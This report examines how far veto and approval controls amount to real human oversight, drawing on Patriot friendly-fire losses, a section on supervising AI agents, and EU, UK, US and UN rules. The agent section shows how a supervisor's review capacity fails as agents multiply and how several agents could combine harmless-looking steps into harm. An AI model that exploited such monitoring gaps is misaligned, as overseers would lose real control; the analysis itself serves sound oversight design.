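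During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, explains that the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units during the main fighting, nine were against real ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

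The evidence that these losses were failures to veto a machine is incomplete, although writers sometimes cite them as examples. Defense Science Board (2005) describes Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and adds that crews had learned to trust its software. The full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't give the mode either battery was using or how long the crew had to decide. The Board's account is consistent with a crew approving a wrong action in semi-automatic mode or not vetoing one in automatic mode.

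The distinction affects what can be learned from the losses. A designer might respond to a failed veto by requiring approval before each launch, but that change would do nothing after a failed approval, because the crew already had to approve.

The Board also said that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships didn't share a reliable picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone". Even its link to battalion headquarters, its closest connection, was sometimes weak. A crew that saw a friendly aircraft labeled as a missile might therefore have had little independent information with which to challenge the label.

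Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, while Patriot had to stop nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very reliable classifier will make some mistakes. The two losses amounted to fewer than one per 20,000 flights, but they meant that nearly one in five Patriot engagements was a mistake. A crew that knew only the loss rate per flight would be much more confident in a launch than one that knew the share of engagements that were mistakes.

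The crews hadn't learned to make this kind of judgement. Hawley reports that tests had shown that the system tended to misclassify targets, but that operators weren't taught this in training. The training emphasised drills, and Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

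Hawley doesn't put most of the blame on the operators. He says designers automated what they could and left the rest to people, without properly checking what that work would involve or whether people could do it. The Army had also tended to put inexperienced staff in important control positions. A veto or approval button would have been of limited use to someone with poor information and no training in when to doubt the computer.

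Patriot crews also had a strong reason not to wait, because a crew that hesitates may die if the approaching object really is an anti-radiation missile. A defibrillator patient who wrongly fails to press the button receives a painful shock but usually survives. Patriot crews risked a death whether they wrongly fired or wrongly held fire, and the information on their display favoured firing.

The Board recommended more human oversight and control of major actions, but it also called for better identification equipment, a shared picture of the airspace and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Safe corridors help because the crew doesn't have to work out in a few seconds whether a label is wrong. According to Hawley, the Board also wanted simulations that included confusing situations and surprises.

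In 2013, a decade after the losses, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) still found that training didn't prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements. It had made the same finding about an earlier version of the software.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Its user could approve each action, veto it during a countdown, interrupt the agent while it works, or undo its actions afterwards. Research on older software gives only partial guidance on which of these to choose. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* covers twenty years of data analysis tools. Mistakes by these tools mostly affect a chart or a model on the analyst's own screen. The effects are harder to reverse when an agent sends an email or deletes a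 customer's records.

With an agent, as with the controller, silence would be weak evidence that the person approves. Letting an unanswered action go ahead makes sense only if the action would be acceptable with nobody watching, or if delay would do more harm than a likely mistake. Restarting a failed website at night might meet this test, but paying an unfamiliar supplier would not.

Train drivers who respond out of habit, without thinking, prevent the automatic action. When an agent needs approval, a user with the same habit would approve every request unread and let the agent do everything, much as if the user had ignored a countdown. For inattentive users, the approval level helps mainly when they are away from the keyboard, because the agent then can't proceed.

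Countdowns could also make an agent slow. If a task takes 200 actions and each has a ten-second window, the agent spends over 33 minutes waiting. If the agent instead needed approval for each action and the user gave it within two seconds, the wait would be under seven minutes, though two seconds is hardly enough to read anything. With a veto, a button to release actions early would reduce the delay, but users might soon press it by reflex as well.

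The agent doesn't need a countdown for every action. If it keeps earlier versions of a file, it can make an edit at once, because the user can undo it. But someone outside the company may read a message as soon as the agent sends it. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send" so that the user can cancel it, and an agent could do the same. However, unlike someone who has just written an email, the agent's user may have to read the message for the first time during the countdown.

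One person may have to supervise many agents at once, which is harder still. Suppose each agent proposes an action every 20 seconds and the supervisor needs 6 seconds to review one. The supervisor can just keep up with three agents, but with ten can review only a third of the actions, however long each countdown lasts.

As a result, the gain from a veto falls quickly. In the earlier calculation, each review was worth 11.55 before subtracting the loss of 1 from waiting. Here every action has that loss, whether or not anyone reviews it.

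| Agents | Actions per minute | Share reviewed | Net gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | All | 10.55 |
| 10 | 30 | 33% | 2.85 |
| 20 | 60 | 17% | 0.93 |
| 40 | 120 | 8% | −0.04 |

With ten or more agents, the supervisor still completes only ten reviews a minute, so each additional agent adds waiting but no extra checking. By forty agents, the veto is slightly worse than letting them act immediately.

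These figures assume that the supervisor reviews actions at random. Sorting them by risk would help, and payments and deletions are easy to flag. Harm that several agents produce through harmless-looking steps is harder to recognise. One agent might copy customer records for a report, a second might compress a folder, and a third might upload the folder to a public website. A supervisor who looked at each notice separately could reasonably allow the first two, and might not know what the uploaded folder contained.

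Copies of the same agent may also make the same mistake at nearly the same time. If twenty agents all misunderstand an instruction, a supervisor who spots the error in one proposal has to find and veto the other nineteen before their countdowns end. A single control that pauses every agent would be faster. It would veto the actions still waiting and stop those already under way, but someone would then have to find out what the agents had left half finished.

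## Does the law count an unused veto as human control?

An unused veto usually doesn't count as human control over decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. European and British data protection law treats a decision as automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it, even if someone could have stopped it. Other rules depend more on whether a person could have intervened. The EU's data protection regulation, its AI Act and the American directive on autonomous weapons don't mention a timed veto, so applying them to one takes some inference.

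### Loan refusals that nobody reads

Suppose a bank's computer drafts 600 loan refusals a day and sends them at five o'clock unless a loan officer vetoes them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank might argue that its refusals aren't solely automated, because an officer could have stopped any of them.

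European regulators anticipated something like this reply in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an independent EU advisory body. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed a line in the draft that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data.

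A loan officer working seven hours has 42 seconds for each of the 600 refusals. If a thorough assessment takes ten minutes, the officer can complete 42 in a day, and the other 558 refusals go out unread. Under the regulators' approach, those 558 are almost certainly automated decisions. The 42 that the officer assessed may well be human decisions, even if the officer vetoed none of them, so the same system can produce both kinds on the same day.

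The bank could argue that its officers control the system as a whole. They might set its lending criteria, check a sample of refusals and halt the entire batch when something looks wrong. This supervision is useful, but Article 22 concerns a decision about a particular person. Checking other people's refusals does little for an applicant whose own refusal nobody opened.

Requiring approval wouldn't necessarily change the answer. An officer who approved all 600 refusals without reading them would be doing the rubber-stamping the regulators had in mind. The legal answer therefore depends on what the officer does, not on whether the system works at the approval level or the veto level, although at the approval level the officer at least presses a key for each decision.

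### When a score becomes the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. It argued that it only produced the scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court observed that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted, an applicant who asked for an explanation might not get one. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated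 the score.

This judgment makes it harder to rely on a human who is free to disagree but hardly ever does. However, nobody in the case had a countdown or a veto button, and the Court did not set a percentage above which a score becomes a decision.

A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. If one in fifty of the bank computer's refusals is wrong, a perfect loan officer would let 98% of them stand, and an officer who never opened a file would let them all stand. The bank would therefore need evidence of how its officers reviewed the files as well as how often they objected.

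Even if the decisions are found to be automated, Article 22 allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces the minimum: the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. In the bank's case, human intervention works more like an undo than a veto, because the applicant has to ask for it, normally after the refusal has arrived.

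### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law firm Wiggin describes a three-part test: the system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved.

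The phrase "in the taking of the decision" seems to exclude a person who only hears appeals. A loan officer with a veto has a better claim to being involved, since the veto window closes before the refusal goes out. But an officer who doesn't use the veto has taken part in the decision only if they studied the file and chose to let the refusal stand, not if they were away at the time.

According to a commentary published by Chambers and Partners, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. A working veto meets both requirements, but the commentary also calls for "active and genuine human involvement", which silence alone does not provide.

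The new article adds a factor that the EU version lacks. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone assessing human involvement must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This factor probably counts against a veto if the officer sees only a score and a proposed refusal. The case for human involvement would be stronger if the officer could also see the applicant's bank statements and an explanation of a missed payment.

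The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on how it interprets the new law, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 29 May, with a final version expected in the summer. In an accompanying impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

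The consequences of the British test have also changed. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO as saying that the Act moved the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank can therefore openly automate most lending decisions if it provides the safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. This gives the bank less reason to employ someone with a veto just to keep its decisions from being classed as automated.

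### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, so the bank's system could fall under both laws.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

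These duties cover several conditions for an effective veto, including competence, authority and a safe state afterwards. But Article 14 doesn't require the system to announce each action and wait. Because it allows outputs to be reversed as well as overridden, a system that acts first and offers a good undo function could also comply. The suitable form of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

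An unused veto is therefore not a breach in itself. If the loan officers have adequate information, training and time, they might go a month without finding anything to veto. A bank that gave one officer 600 files a day would find it harder to show that its oversight was effective. The Act sets no minimum length for the veto window, so a regulator would have to judge whether it was long enough for the task.

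Article 14 does require positive approval in one case. With remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The explicit requirement for this case suggests that the drafters left the veto level open for other high-risk systems.

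None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that came into force that July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

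Once the rules apply, the bank could comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. Its officers might be well trained and able to stop any of the refusals but have read only some of them.

### A weapon that an operator can stop

American policy addresses the unused veto more directly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes systems that operators can override, so a weapon that picks a target, counts down and fires unless someone vetoes counts as autonomous.

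The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" if it gives operators the ability to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition sets the deadline by the amount of harm rather than a fixed number of seconds. It covers stopping an engagement already under way as well as vetoing one before it starts. If a weapon launches three missiles in succession and the operator halts it after the first, the supervision may have worked, provided the damage from the first was acceptable. If the first target is a friendly aircraft, the operator has to intervene before launch or while the missile can still be diverted or destroyed.

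A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The computer may find targets, rank them and time the shot, but the operator must keep control of the selection. It is hard to say that an operator has selected a target by not vetoing it, so the directive's distinction is close to the one between Levels 5 and 6. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would count as autonomous.

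Supervision still makes a legal difference. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target only equipment, such as incoming missiles. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. A weapon qualifies only if its operators can intervene, whether or not they ever do.

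That ability may be weakest in the attacks for which the exemption exists. If twenty missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs six seconds to check each one, ten will go unchecked. A reasonable defence of the exemption is that failing to fire could kill everyone on the ship and the targets aren't people. But this defence depends on the kind of target and the danger of delay, and the operator is a limited safeguard.

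The directive also sets requirements for the quality of supervision. Operators need displays they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing and clear ways to switch functions on and off. Weapons must be tested realistically, and people must be trained in the weapons' limits. Every design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise some of that judgement before the weapon is activated, by choosing where and when to use it, so an operator who lets a countdown expire hasn't necessarily broken the policy.

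Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 text had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so this matters less than it might seem. Human Rights Watch also wanted the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers, which allow the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

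These definitions may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the American think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as the most recent update. CSIS argues that the definition should also cover the software that links sensors, commanders and weapons. A veto might then be part of the software that proposes targets, separate from the weapon that hits them.

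NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes military targeting principles approved in April that envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Like "human on the loop", the phrase does not specify whether the human gets any notice before the AI acts. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

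International law has no agreed answer. States discussed autonomous weapons at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure.

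The conference therefore didn't settle whether a weapon needs a human's approval, a veto or only a means of stopping it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a ban, adding a veto might not make a prohibited weapon lawful. For now, the existing law of war applies to the people who use these weapons, whatever the level of automation.

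### A car that changes lanes by itself

UN Regulation No. 171 covers cars that can steer, brake and accelerate for long periods while the driver remains responsible. It distinguishes between manoeuvres the driver starts, those the driver confirms and those the system starts. Amendments in 2025 allowed system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways.

A lane change that the driver has to confirm is at the approval level, since the car stays in its lane if the driver does nothing. A lane change that the car starts is at the veto level only if the driver learns of it in advance and can prevent it. A driver who can only steer back after the car starts moving across is interrupting the lane change rather than vetoing it, and may be left straddling two lanes.

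Suppose the car gives three seconds' notice at 120 kilometres per hour. It covers 100 metres in that time, while a car coming up behind at 160 kilometres per hour gets 33 metres closer. A driver who has been checking the mirrors could easily object in time, but one who has been looking at a phone would first have to find out what is in the next lane.

To address this problem, the regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to give increasingly strong warnings if not. This checks the person as well as the control, although watching the road doesn't guarantee that a driver has judged a particular lane change. If an attentive driver lets the car change lanes, the manoeuvre is still part of their driving and they are responsible for it. Silence has nearly the opposite legal effect in the bank, where a refusal that nobody has read is the computer's decision.

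This difference makes some sense. The driver is in the car, has a strong interest in avoiding a crash and can watch the whole manoeuvre. The loan officer may never see the file and bears none of the loss when the bank wrongly refuses an applicant. But it could be unfair to hold a driver responsible for a bad lane change if the driver had too little notice to prevent it.

### Testing the control or its use

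The rules differ in how far they depend on what the human did.

| Rule | Main test | When nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person genuinely took part in the decision | Automated, unless someone properly reviewed it |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Probably automated, unless someone properly reviewed it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | Oversight may still be adequate |
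| US Directive 3000.09 | Whether operators can stop an engagement in time | The weapon is autonomous, but may count as supervised |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Whether the driver is attentive and can intervene | The driver remains responsible |

Before anyone relies on a control, an inspector can test it by pressing the button and timing how long the system takes to stop. Checking how people use the control is harder, because an unused veto leaves nothing in the log to show whether anyone read the file.

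The bank could record which files its officers opened and for how long, or ask them to note a reason for letting a refusal stand. It could also plant mistakes and count how many they catch. But if officers have to write a note for every file, the bank could hold each refusal until the note is complete, which would amount to the approval level. Operators on a ship under missile attack have no time to write notes, so they would have to show in exercises beforehand that they can stop a wrong engagement in time.
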